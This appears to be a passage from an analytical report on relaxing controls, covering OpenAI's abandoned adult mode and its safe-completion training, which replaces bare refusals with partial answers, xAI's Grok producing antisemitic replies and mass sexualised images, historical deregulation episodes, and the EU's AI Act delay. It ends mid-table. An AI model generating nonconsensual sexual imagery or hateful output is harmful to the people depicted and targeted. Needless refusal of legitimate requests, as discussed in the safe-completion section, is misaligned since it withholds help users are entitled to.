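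OpenAI dropped the plan only partly because of technical faults. Its advisers on well-being warned of emotional dependence, some staff thought the feature had little to do with the company's mission, and investors saw a small gain for a large risk to its reputation. The reversal therefore doesn't show that adult mode would have been unstable in use, since nobody outside the company ever used it. OpenAI announced adult mode before its safeguard worked, but because it hadn't released the feature, it could withdraw the plan with little damage beyond embarrassment.

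### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI made a less conspicuous change when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a new training method that evaluates the answer instead of the request. The model may now give general information on some subjects it used to refuse, such as an overview of the methods car thieves use, as long as the answer doesn't make a crime materially easier. It still declines if the user states an intention to do harm.

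During training, each answer to a safety-related request gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is r = h × s. Suppose, for example, that someone asks for the exact wiring needed to set off fireworks remotely.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete wiring details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice plus a few risky figures | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
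| General advice and the relevant safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets almost no reward, so training favors the most useful answer that stays within the rules. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also prevents high helpfulness from making up for a seriously unsafe answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with a matched control, which most cases in deployed products lack. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, and gave both about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The version trained to give partial answers was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The two were about equally safe overall on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. The version that gives partial answers was slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think these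 extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on requests related to wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The released models differed more. GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology questions, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 was a more capable model trained on different data, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the new method.

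Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a model could gain a point just by replacing a bare refusal (scored 1) with safety education (scored 2). The graders also scored each answer separately, which wouldn't catch a user who pieces together a plan from several permitted overviews.

OpenAI tightened its rule on requests that sounded innocent while loosening its rule on those that sounded bad. In the paper's main example, o3 gave full technical details in answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnics, but refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the question was neutral. The result is good evidence that a company can refuse less without becoming less safe, provided it replaces the refusals with a better-aimed control. It is much weaker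 evidence about what happens when a company drops a rule without replacing it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper, is more cautious in one respect, because it keeps the line between answering and refusing where it is and tries to make the refusals more constructive.

### Looser rules for vetted users

A company can also loosen a rule for only some customers. It might check that an applicant works in computer security and then unblock questions about certain attacks for that person's account. Microsoft similarly requires customers to get approval before turning its filters off. Governments can restrict access too, as the US government did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

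When a company gives a looser version of a model only to vetted applicants, much of the risk depends on how well the vetting works. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applicants are criminals and the vetting catches 90% of them. Ten criminals would get the looser version, compared with 100 if every applicant got it. The benefit shrinks if criminals can buy or steal approved accounts. A fair evaluation would therefore compare misuse on approved accounts with misuse on ordinary ones, and count the legitimate work that the stricter version would have blocked.

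If the company fine-tunes a separate model for vetted users, instead of giving them the public one with a weaker filter, that model may become more permissive about fraud and other subjects as well as hacking. Few security researchers would notice, because they would have no reason to ask it about those subjects.

### What a company can take back

xAI could silence Grok for everyone at once because the model runs on computers the company controls. Speed makes a great difference to the total harm. At the average pace of early January, Grok was producing about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had stopped this after 16 hours, as it stopped the antisemitic replies, the total would have been roughly 130,000 instead of 1.8 million.

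But a company can only change what its model produces in the future. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X as of 15 January. People may also have saved copies of the images that X removed.

With an open-weight model, the developer can't correct even future behaviour. It can publish a stricter version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it and pass it on. If someone else has removed the refusals, the developer may not know that the altered copy exists. Enforcement then has to focus on the websites that offer the tool or host the results, which is slow. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake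 pornography, though only eight had manipulated images online at the time. They write that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, where the EU's strongest duties don't apply. They want the ban on undressing apps to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence before loosening the controls on a model whose weights it will publish than on a model it hosts, because it can try a looser hosted version on a few users for a week and then withdraw it.

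These four cases can't show how often relaxations go wrong, because they are not a representative sample. Journalists wrote about Grok because it praised Hitler and undressed people in images. In February 2025 OpenAI had already relaxed its written rules to allow erotica in appropriate contexts. That change, which Nolan calls quieter, drew far less attention than a feature that never appeared. Companies' own papers are likely to be biased toward successes. OpenAI had more reason to publish a result showing that its new method was safer and more helpful than one showing the opposite.

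xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, so a researcher could begin to estimate a failure rate by listing the edits that loosened controls and counting how many led to problems. The list would be incomplete, because xAI says the instructions behind Grok's worst text incident were introduced through a code change.

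## Historical evidence from partial reform and deregulation

Companies began loosening the rules on chatbots only a few years ago, and nobody has counted the attempts. Governments have been loosening other controls for centuries, and researchers have good records of a few of these episodes and something to compare them with. Researchers can use those few to test theories about raised expectations and mismatched controls, which they cannot test by experimenting on a model's weights.

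### The emancipation of Russia's serfs

In 1856 Tsar Alexander II warned Moscow's nobles that if the state did not abolish serfdom, the serfs would eventually do it themselves. He freed the serfs five years later, largely to prevent a revolt. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) tests whether the reform calmed the countryside. It covers 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, coded from chronicles that Soviet historians compiled mostly from state archives.

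The comparison group was the peasants living on state or royal family land, slightly less than half of the total. The 1861 reform did not directly affect them. A war or a change in record-keeping that raised recorded unrest equally in both groups would not affect the comparison. The table shows how the yearly number of disturbances in an average province changed from its level in 1851–60. A "refusal" here means that peasants would not pay rent, work the landlord's fields or accept the terms of the reform.

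| Type of disturbance and period | Serfs and former serfs | State and royal peasants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 1861–62 | +8.35 | −0.04 |
| Refusals, 1863–71 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Theft and violence, 1861–62 | +1.94 | −0.04 |
| Theft and violence, 1863–71 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Refusals among the former serfs rose by 720%, from a little over one a year in each province to between nine and ten. That percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Unrest had already grown after Russia lost the Crimean War, and Alexander had publicly announced in December 1858 that serfdom would end. Measured against 1858–60 alone, refusals rose by about 270%. This is still a very large effect, and it also appears in data drawn only from the archive that held the political police's records.

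The peasants were angry mostly about the terms of their liberation. They gained personal freedom at once, but to own all the land they farmed, which they already considered theirs, they had to buy it, and they usually needed the landlord's agreement. Payments to the state would run for 49 years. A landlord and his peasants could instead agree on a free plot of only a quarter of the maximum allotment. Of the 387 disturbances in 1861–62 that the chronicles link to liberation, 350 were over its terms.

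Finkel and his co-authors trace much of this to the weakness of the state. The government had no national land register and few surveyors, so it let landlords draft the charters that set out how much land their former serfs would get and what they would owe. Many landlords kept the best fields for themselves. The government appointed "peace arbitrators" to check the charters, but it drew them from the nobility, and landlords harassed those who sided with the peasants. Leo Tolstoy, who served as one, wrote that the local nobles wanted to thrash him. By the start of 1863, about 73,000 charters were in force, and peasants had signed only about half.

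Many disturbances were refusals of duties that the reform had left in place, so they count as spillover. Tocqueville would have expected this, but Finkel and colleagues could not observe expectations directly, so they could not determine how much of it came from raised hopes. They did find 63 disturbances between 1861 and 1863 tied to a belief that a second, more generous liberation was coming. They also found more unrest over liberation in provinces with fertile soil, where peasants had more to gain by fighting for land and landlords by withholding it. That pattern fits both raised hopes and resentment at a bad deal.

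The study does not test the strong form of the claim about partial relaxation. The reform gave no group of serfs both freedom and a full allotment of free land, so the study can't compare partial reform with full reform. The old order also did not collapse. The army sent more than 80 regiments to restore control, and from 1863 disturbances were about as frequent as before the reform, though they were larger and more often brought in troops. Some historians blame the unfinished reform for the revolutions of 1905 and 1917, but the study can't test this because its data end in 1871.

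*Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* (Finkel and Gehlbach, 2020) extends the argument to the Ottoman Empire, ancient Rome, revolutionary France and Latin America. Finkel and Gehlbach treat a promised reform as an implicit contract. A weak state has to rely on local people who benefit from the existing arrangement to carry out the reform, and citizens rebel when the result falls short of the promise. This is more specific than the claim that partial reform is dangerous, because it predicts that the same reform would cause less unrest if the state could deliver what it had announced. However, the evidence from these additional cases is narrative, without a comparison group like the one in the Russian case.

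### Civil war in half-democratic countries

Research on whether regimes between autocracy and democracy have the most civil wars comes closer to testing the strong form, because it compares the middle with both ends. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001) found that from 1816 to 1992 full democracies and harsh autocracies had few civil wars. Regimes in between were the most prone to conflict, even when they had had time to settle after a regime change.

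Much of this research relied on Polity, an index that scores countries from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (Vreeland, 2008) argued that some of the index's components partly measure violence. One category within these components covers political competition that is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", which may include civil war itself, and countries in that category tend to get middling scores. When Vreeland removed these components, the link between middling scores and civil war disappeared.

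An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 30 autocracies, 30 mixed regimes and 30 democracies, and three countries in each group have a civil war, so regime type makes no difference. Now suppose the index classifies two of the warring autocracies and two of the warring democracies as mixed regimes because of their violence. The mixed group then has seven wars among 34 countries, or 21%, and each of the other groups has one among 28, or less than 4%.

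The components Vreeland removed also contain real information about political competition, so his corrected index might miss a real effect. Later researchers therefore turned to other data and methods. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, counted over 100 studies of the question, with inconclusive results. Most had assumed in advance what shape the relationship would take. Jones and Lupu instead used a machine-learning method that estimates the shape from the data. They found the most consistent support for more violence in regimes between autocracy and democracy for minor civil conflicts, and none for government repression.

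Other researchers examined the components of democracy separately. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (2016) uses detailed data on individual institutions and attributes the higher risk of civil war in partly democratic countries to liberal freedoms, such as those of speech and association. Cleaner elections were associated with a roughly steady fall in that risk. Bartusevičius and Skaaning (2018), in *Revisiting democratic civil peace*, classified regimes from 1817 to 2006 by their elections. Full democracies were the most peaceful, and autocracies that held uncompetitive elections, an intermediate case, were more peaceful than those that held none, which is the reverse of what the strong form predicts.

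A weaker version of the original finding still has support. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-national studies from the past decade and concluded that lasting liberal democracies tend to be peaceful and hybrid regimes more prone to conflict, though this depends on the type of conflict and other conditions. But Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020) wrote in *Which institutions matter?* that decades of research had produced no consensus on democratic institutions and civil war.

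Even if mixed regimes were clearly more prone to civil war than autocracies or democracies, this would be hard to use as evidence about loosening controls, because not all of them got there by loosening. Some are autocracies that have opened up, some are democracies in decline, and others have been mixed for decades. Hegre and colleagues noted that political change seemed to go with violence whether it led towards democracy or away from it. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* reports that mixed regimes are most likely to have a civil war early on, which suggests that some of the danger comes from the transition. If tightening political control is also risky, part of the apparent risk of loosening it comes from change in either direction.

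### Bank crises after financial liberalisation

From the 1970s onwards, many governments stopped setting interest rates and directing bank lending, and a wave of bank failures followed. In *The Twin Crises* (1999), Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart studied 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. In 18 of them, the government had liberalised the financial sector within the previous five years.

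The 18 crises should be compared with the number expected by chance, because so many governments liberalised in this period that a crisis could easily follow a liberalisation by coincidence. If 40% of all the years in the sample had fallen within five years of a liberalisation (an invented figure), about 10 of the 26 crises would have done so even if liberalisation had no effect. Eighteen would still be many more than that, but the excess over chance would be only about eight crises.

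In *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (1998), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 53 countries from 1980 to 1995, including years without banking crises. They dated liberalisation from when a country freed its interest rates. Crises were more likely in liberalised systems, even after they allowed for economic conditions such as growth and inflation. The increased risk usually appeared some years after liberalisation began, so a government that judged the policy by its first year could have called it a success too early. The effect was weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law, less corruption and better enforcement of contracts.

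A common explanation is that governments gave banks more freedom but kept protecting them from the consequences of their decisions. If the state guarantees deposits, savers have little reason to care what a bank does with their money. A bank close to failure can then attract deposits by offering high interest and use them to make risky loans, since its owners keep any profits and the state covers most of the losses. Before deregulation, limits on interest rates and lending had restrained this behavior, as had inspectors where there were enough of them. The savings and loan crisis in the United States followed this pattern. In the early 1980s Congress raised the limit on insured deposits and let savings institutions make riskier loans, while supervision stayed thin. The failures cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

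Liberalisation may still have been worthwhile despite the crises it brought. In *Decomposing the Effects of Financial Liberalization* (2006), Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann estimated its effects on growth and on the chance of a crisis together. They found that the direct gain in growth far outweighed the average loss from additional crises. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose liberalisation adds one percentage point to growth each year and raises the yearly chance of a crisis from 2% to 4%. If a crisis destroys 10% of a year's output, the extra risk reduces the yearly gain by an average of 0.2 points, to 0.8.

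An average like this doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed, and the people who lose their savings or jobs in a crisis may have gained little from the boom. It also depends on the economy recovering, whereas some of the harms people fear from other kinds of loosening can't be undone. But the result is a good reason not to judge whether a relaxation failed by counting crises. None of these three studies tested whether half-liberalised banks did worse than fully liberalised ones, so they support at most the weak form of the claim.

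### California's electricity crisis

California's legislature voted in 1996 to open the state's electricity market. The big private utilities sold many of their power stations and, from 1998, bought most of their electricity in a daily wholesale market where prices could move freely. But the legislature froze the price the utilities charged households and firms. The freeze was meant to help the utilities, because wholesale prices were expected to fall and they could use the margin to pay off old investments.

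In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California soared. Dry weather had cut hydroelectric supply, natural gas had become more expensive and demand was high. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak (2002) estimated in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* that spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, which is sellers' ability to raise prices above the competitive level, for example by withholding supply.

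The freeze then worked against the utilities, which had to buy electricity for much more than they could charge. Customers still paid the old price, so they had no reason to use less. As the utilities' debts grew, generators became reluctant to sell to them. The state began buying power itself in January 2001 and had rolling blackouts that winter and spring. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April.

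San Diego shows what would have happened without the freeze. Its utility had paid off its old investments by 1999, so its retail prices were free when the crisis began. Customers' bills roughly doubled within months, and the legislature capped them in September 2000. Until then, free retail prices had shifted the losses from the utility to households. They also did little to reduce sellers' market power, partly because most customers had no meter showing hourly prices. The freeze explains why other utilities went broke, but most of the rise in wholesale prices had other causes.

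Other states that opened their wholesale markets at about the same time avoided a similar collapse. In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (2008), Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia compared California with New England and the mid-Atlantic market known as PJM. Companies that sold wholesale power in the two eastern markets had often promised to supply retail customers at set prices. High wholesale prices would have cost them money on those promises, so they had less reason to push prices up. California's utilities, by contrast, had sold many of their power stations without long-term contracts to buy the output back. Retail price controls were thus compatible with a free wholesale market when supply commitments or long-term contracts linked the two.

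The crisis eased in mid-2001, after federal regulators limited wholesale prices across the western states, California signed long-term contracts and retail prices rose. That September the state also stopped customers from switching to new suppliers. Parts of this reversal stayed in place for many years after the crisis ended.

### China's two price tracks

China also kept controlled and free prices for the same goods, and for much longer. From the mid-1980s, state factories worked under the dual-track system that Lau and colleagues modelled, with official prices for planned quotas and market prices for the rest. The government did not raise most quotas in line with output, so the planned share of the economy shrank. By the mid-1990s, more than nine-tenths of retail sales were at market prices.

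China's economy grew by about 9% a year in the 1980s. Wei Li's *The Impact of Economic Reform on the Performance of Chinese State Enterprises* (1997) followed 272 state enterprises from 1980 to 1989 and found that their productivity had improved markedly. This is better evidence of the effect of enterprise reform than national growth, which also reflected farm reform and the movement of workers out of agriculture. But the reforms affected every firm in the study, so it has no comparison group like Russia's state peasants.

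The arrangement held, but officials and their relatives profiteered by buying goods at planned prices and reselling them at market prices, as Bramall described. In the summer of 1988, the leadership announced that it would soon free most of the remaining prices. People emptied their bank accounts and hoarded goods, and inflation for the year reached almost 19%. The government shelved the plan and tightened controls again. Anger about inflation and official profiteering contributed to the 1989 protests. The worst economic panic of the reform thus came when the government tried to move quickly beyond partial reform, although rapid credit growth had already been pushing prices up.

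### What separates the cases

The clearest difference is whether the remaining controls imposed a limited obligation. China's quotas covered a fixed quantity and left producers free to make their own decisions beyond it, whereas California's frozen retail price applied to every unit utilities sold, however much they had paid for it. Deposit guarantees had a similar defect, because the state's exposure grew with every deposit a reckless bank attracted. A fixed obligation is safer to leave in place than an open-ended one because its cost doesn't depend on what newly deregulated firms choose to do.

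Supervision matters too, but a capable government is not enough. California's regulators were far better equipped than the tsar's officials, but they controlled retail prices while a federal agency controlled wholesale prices, and that agency resisted firm price limits for months. Russia's government had authority over the whole reform but didn't know what was happening on the estates. China's planners already had a system of quotas and deliveries, so they needed no new institution before they started.

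The order of reforms often determines whether supervision exists when it is needed. A government can free interest rates by decree but needs years to train bank inspectors, so if it starts both on the same day, banks will set their own rates for a while with hardly any inspectors to supervise them. California likewise let utilities sell their power stations before they had secured contracts for future supply.

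Speed alone explains less. China reformed slowly over a decade, and its attempt to hurry ended badly, but Russia's reform also had a gradual stage. Unrest rose sharply in 1861 and 1862, while former serfs were in a transitional status and landlords drew up the charters. A slow reform gives people time to adjust if its terms are settled, but also time to fight over any terms left open. There are few cases, and each failure had several faults, so we can't isolate any of these factors from the others.

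### Governments that reform because they are in trouble

Governments often loosen controls because something has already gone wrong. Alexander II acted after a lost war and growing peasant unrest, and California opened its market partly because its electricity was among the most expensive in the country. Places that loosen controls may therefore do worse afterwards than places that don't, even if the loosening has no effect.

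In an invented example, 40 of 100 governments are in trouble and face a 30% risk of crisis, while the other 60 are calm and face a 5% risk. Loosening controls changes neither risk. If 30 of the troubled governments loosen controls but only 10 of the calm ones do, the average risk of crisis is about 24% among governments that loosen controls and about 9% among those that don't.

| Governments | In trouble | Calm | Expected crises | Crisis rate |
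|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened controls | 30 | 10 | 9.5 | 24% |
| Kept controls | 10 | 50 | 5.5 | 9% |

Loosening appears to make a crisis more than twice as likely. Researchers could remove this illusion by comparing troubled governments only with other troubled ones, but they would need to measure the trouble. Economic statistics reflect some of it, but not a finance minister's private knowledge that the banks are insolvent.

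The bias can also make reform look stabilizing. If a government reforms when unrest is at its peak, unrest will probably fall afterwards whatever the government does, and people will credit the reform. The Russian study is stronger than most because it compares serfs with state peasants, who lived under the same tsar and through the same war. It still assumes that unrest in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. But serfs might have rebelled anyway, for reasons that didn't apply to state peasants.

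Instability can also cause changes in a regime, rather than result from them. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues use the same period of Russian history to study how earlier peasant rebellion affected the representation that the government later granted. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) found that the start of a conflict causes a large fall in democracy that continues for nearly a decade and doesn't reverse. The fall appears only in certain cases, including first-time conflicts and wars within a country. A democracy could therefore become a mixed regime because of its first civil war, and a second civil war would then count as a war in a mixed regime. The common precaution of using each country's regime score from the year before a war would not prevent this.

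The choice of cases also biases the evidence. California's electricity crisis is famous, but arguments about deregulation rarely mention the states that opened their electricity markets without incident. Finkel and colleagues chose Russia because the standard theory gave reform an especially good chance of reducing unrest there. That makes Russia a strong counterexample to the belief that concessions reliably calm people down, but one deliberately chosen case can't show how often concessions increase unrest.

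## How the European Union postponed part of its AI Act

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act, six days before the first of those rules would have taken effect. The Act became law in 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to test and document them and check them for bias, requires openness about some other uses, and leaves most alone. Examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The Act puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

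### What moved and what stayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It loosened some rules, left others unchanged and added new ones.

| Rule | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorting | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
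| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus postponed only one of the transparency duties, the marking of AI output. The Omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, such as systems for policing and banking. The Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate.

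According to the text in the EU's Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The June dates match those in a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which gives the vote as 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which reports the Council's approval. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which must be a mistake.

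Some of the loosening has no end date. Machinery used to fall directly under the Act's high-risk rules, but the Commission will now write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They describe the safeguards against this as in limbo until August 2028. The rules for AI in other products also begin then, so machinery workers will wait no longer than anyone else for equal protection if the Commission's requirements are on time and as strict.

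### The missing standards

Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into specific steps, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet that duty. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers wrote that month that the rest were still in development.

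The argument from sequencing is that companies cannot meet a duty until someone has specified what it requires. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software must check its training data for bias. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. If the standard later requires other tests, the company may have to redo the work. Small firms would find this hardest, since they can least afford lawyers to interpret the law.

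This shows that early compliance would be expensive, but not that it would be impossible. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the missing national authorities a bigger obstacle, because the law needs somebody to enforce it. The Omnibus itself justifies the new dates by the risk of much higher costs, a weaker claim than impossibility. Impossibility is more plausible for systems that need approval from an outside assessor, such as some biometric ones, because companies can't get that approval until governments have designated assessors.

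The EU's treatment of general-purpose models also weakens the argument. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, yet it let enforcement begin on schedule and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. This approach may be easier with a few large developers than with thousands of firms selling high-risk systems. Still, it suggests that the Commission could have relied on interim guidance for at least some of the high-risk duties.

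Postponing the deadline to wait for standards may also slow work on them, since the committees writing them have less reason to hurry. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If most of the standards arrive in autumn 2027, companies will have only weeks to apply them, and legislators will again have to decide whether to postpone.

### The ban on undressing apps

The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A flood of such images from Grok had made the issue urgent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

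The ban applies to a provider that built the system for this purpose. It also applies if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent them. Under the law, these steps can include refusal training, filters and limits on use. A company that loosens these guardrails on an image generator could therefore now break the law, even if it never meant the tool to undress anyone. But the ban excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced.

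On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), which cites research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the new rule, like the postponed ones, needs working authorities to enforce it. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier.

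### Critics who want more rules and critics who want fewer

Civil-society groups objected to the delay partly because they feared what this report calls spillover. Their worry is political, that companies that have won one concession will expect another. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the outcome emboldens industry lobbying and sets a precedent for weakening other digital laws. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the EU reopened the Act before some of its main safeguards had started to apply, instead of putting the effort into guidance and enforcement.

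Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports a more concrete worry, that the delay will let more systems avoid the high-risk duties. These duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that sells one unit of a model before then can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. The original Act included this exemption, but the delay gives companies longer to use it. Suppose companies launch 50 high-risk models a month and never significantly redesign half of them. A 16-month delay would let another 800 models onto the market before the rules start, and 400 of those would stay exempt permanently.

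Two things limit the damage. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, so the permanent gap mostly concerns private uses such as hiring and lending. Software that nobody improves also tends to lose customers. But a company might delay a useful redesign, even one that would make its product safer, to keep the exemption.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. Her judgement is somewhat too dismissive, because the Omnibus did reduce paperwork for smaller firms and allow the Commission to switch off duties that overlap with product-safety law. But most of the high-risk duties will return in 2027 and 2028 largely unchanged.

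Raposo's criticism suggests a different reason to expect more delays. If the duties are too hard to meet, companies will ask for another postponement whether or not the first one raised their hopes. The state of the standards in late 2027 could help distinguish these explanations. If the standards are ready and companies still demand a delay, EDRi's account becomes more plausible, although the duties might still be too demanding. If the standards are late again, that is enough to explain the demand.

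### Whether the loosening has spread

Industry has asked for more than a delay. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the technology lobby group CCIA called for "bolder" action when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. CCIA wanted, for example, to raise the computing power threshold above which the law treats a model as a systemic risk. In the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus EAIF Statement*, AI companies welcomed the proposal and hoped for further changes in a coming review of EU digital law. These requests were for weaker rules, not a second postponement, and they came before legislators had agreed to anything, so winning the delay can't have caused them.

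The EU is also loosening its data-protection rules. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to support wider use of personal data for training AI. This proposal belonged to the same package as the AI delay, so both probably came from one decision to deregulate, even though the proposal resembles the spread that EDRi predicted. A proposal to weaken another law would be better evidence of spillover if nobody had planned it before the AI delay passed.

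One related task, setting up the EU's register of high-risk systems, did fall behind schedule. The day after the Omnibus took effect, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the register would not be ready until the second half of 2027. The delay may matter little if the register opens before the duties start that December.

Legislators also rejected some of the proposed loosening. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their makers consider low-risk. Sixty organisations, public bodies and individuals opposed this in a joint letter, which EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes, and the final law kept the duty in a simpler form. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), otherwise very critical, acknowledges that legislators rejected some of the most dangerous changes. The loosening therefore did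 not get out of control, at least during these negotiations.

There is little public evidence on whether companies have cut their compliance spending. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), but they may still have kept their compliance teams. Law firms are urging clients to keep preparing. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new law a trigger to move from monitoring to implementation, though the firm sells compliance advice and so has an interest in saying this. A proper test would track the same companies' compliance budgets from before November 2025, when they first had good reason to expect a delay.

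The delay didn't create the differences in how ready member states are. The Act's chapter on governance had applied since August 2025, yet the German parliament scheduled its vote on the national implementing law for 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Slow governments were one reason the EU postponed the rules. If enforcement in those countries later proves weak, blaming the postponement may reverse cause and effect, as can happen when governments deregulate because they are already in trouble.

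### No working control to remove

The European delay cannot yet show what happens when a government removes a working control, because the high-risk duties had never applied. Nobody has measured how much harm they prevent. If a biased hiring program turns away good applicants in 2027, the Act might have prevented it, but there is no earlier period under the high-risk rules to compare with.

The Omnibus did loosen one small duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Researchers could compare staff training at the same firms before and after July 2026. However, because the duty is mild and training budgets depend on many other things, they could learn little about the high-risk rules even from a clear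 fall in training.

The staggered dates will allow a more useful comparison. From December 2027 to August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems but not yet to AI inside products. If testing and documentation improve among makers of stand-alone systems but not among companies that build AI into products, the rules are probably responsible. This comparison would measure the effect of introducing a control. The effect of removing one later could be smaller, because a company that has hired testers and built its records may keep them.

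## How the United States loosened and retightened frontier AI controls

Unlike the EU, which postponed rules that had not yet taken effect, the US government restricted two AI models that people were already using, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. This episode, in June 2026, was the sharpest of several changes in US policy on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

| Date | What happened | Effect on controls |
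|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | Looser |
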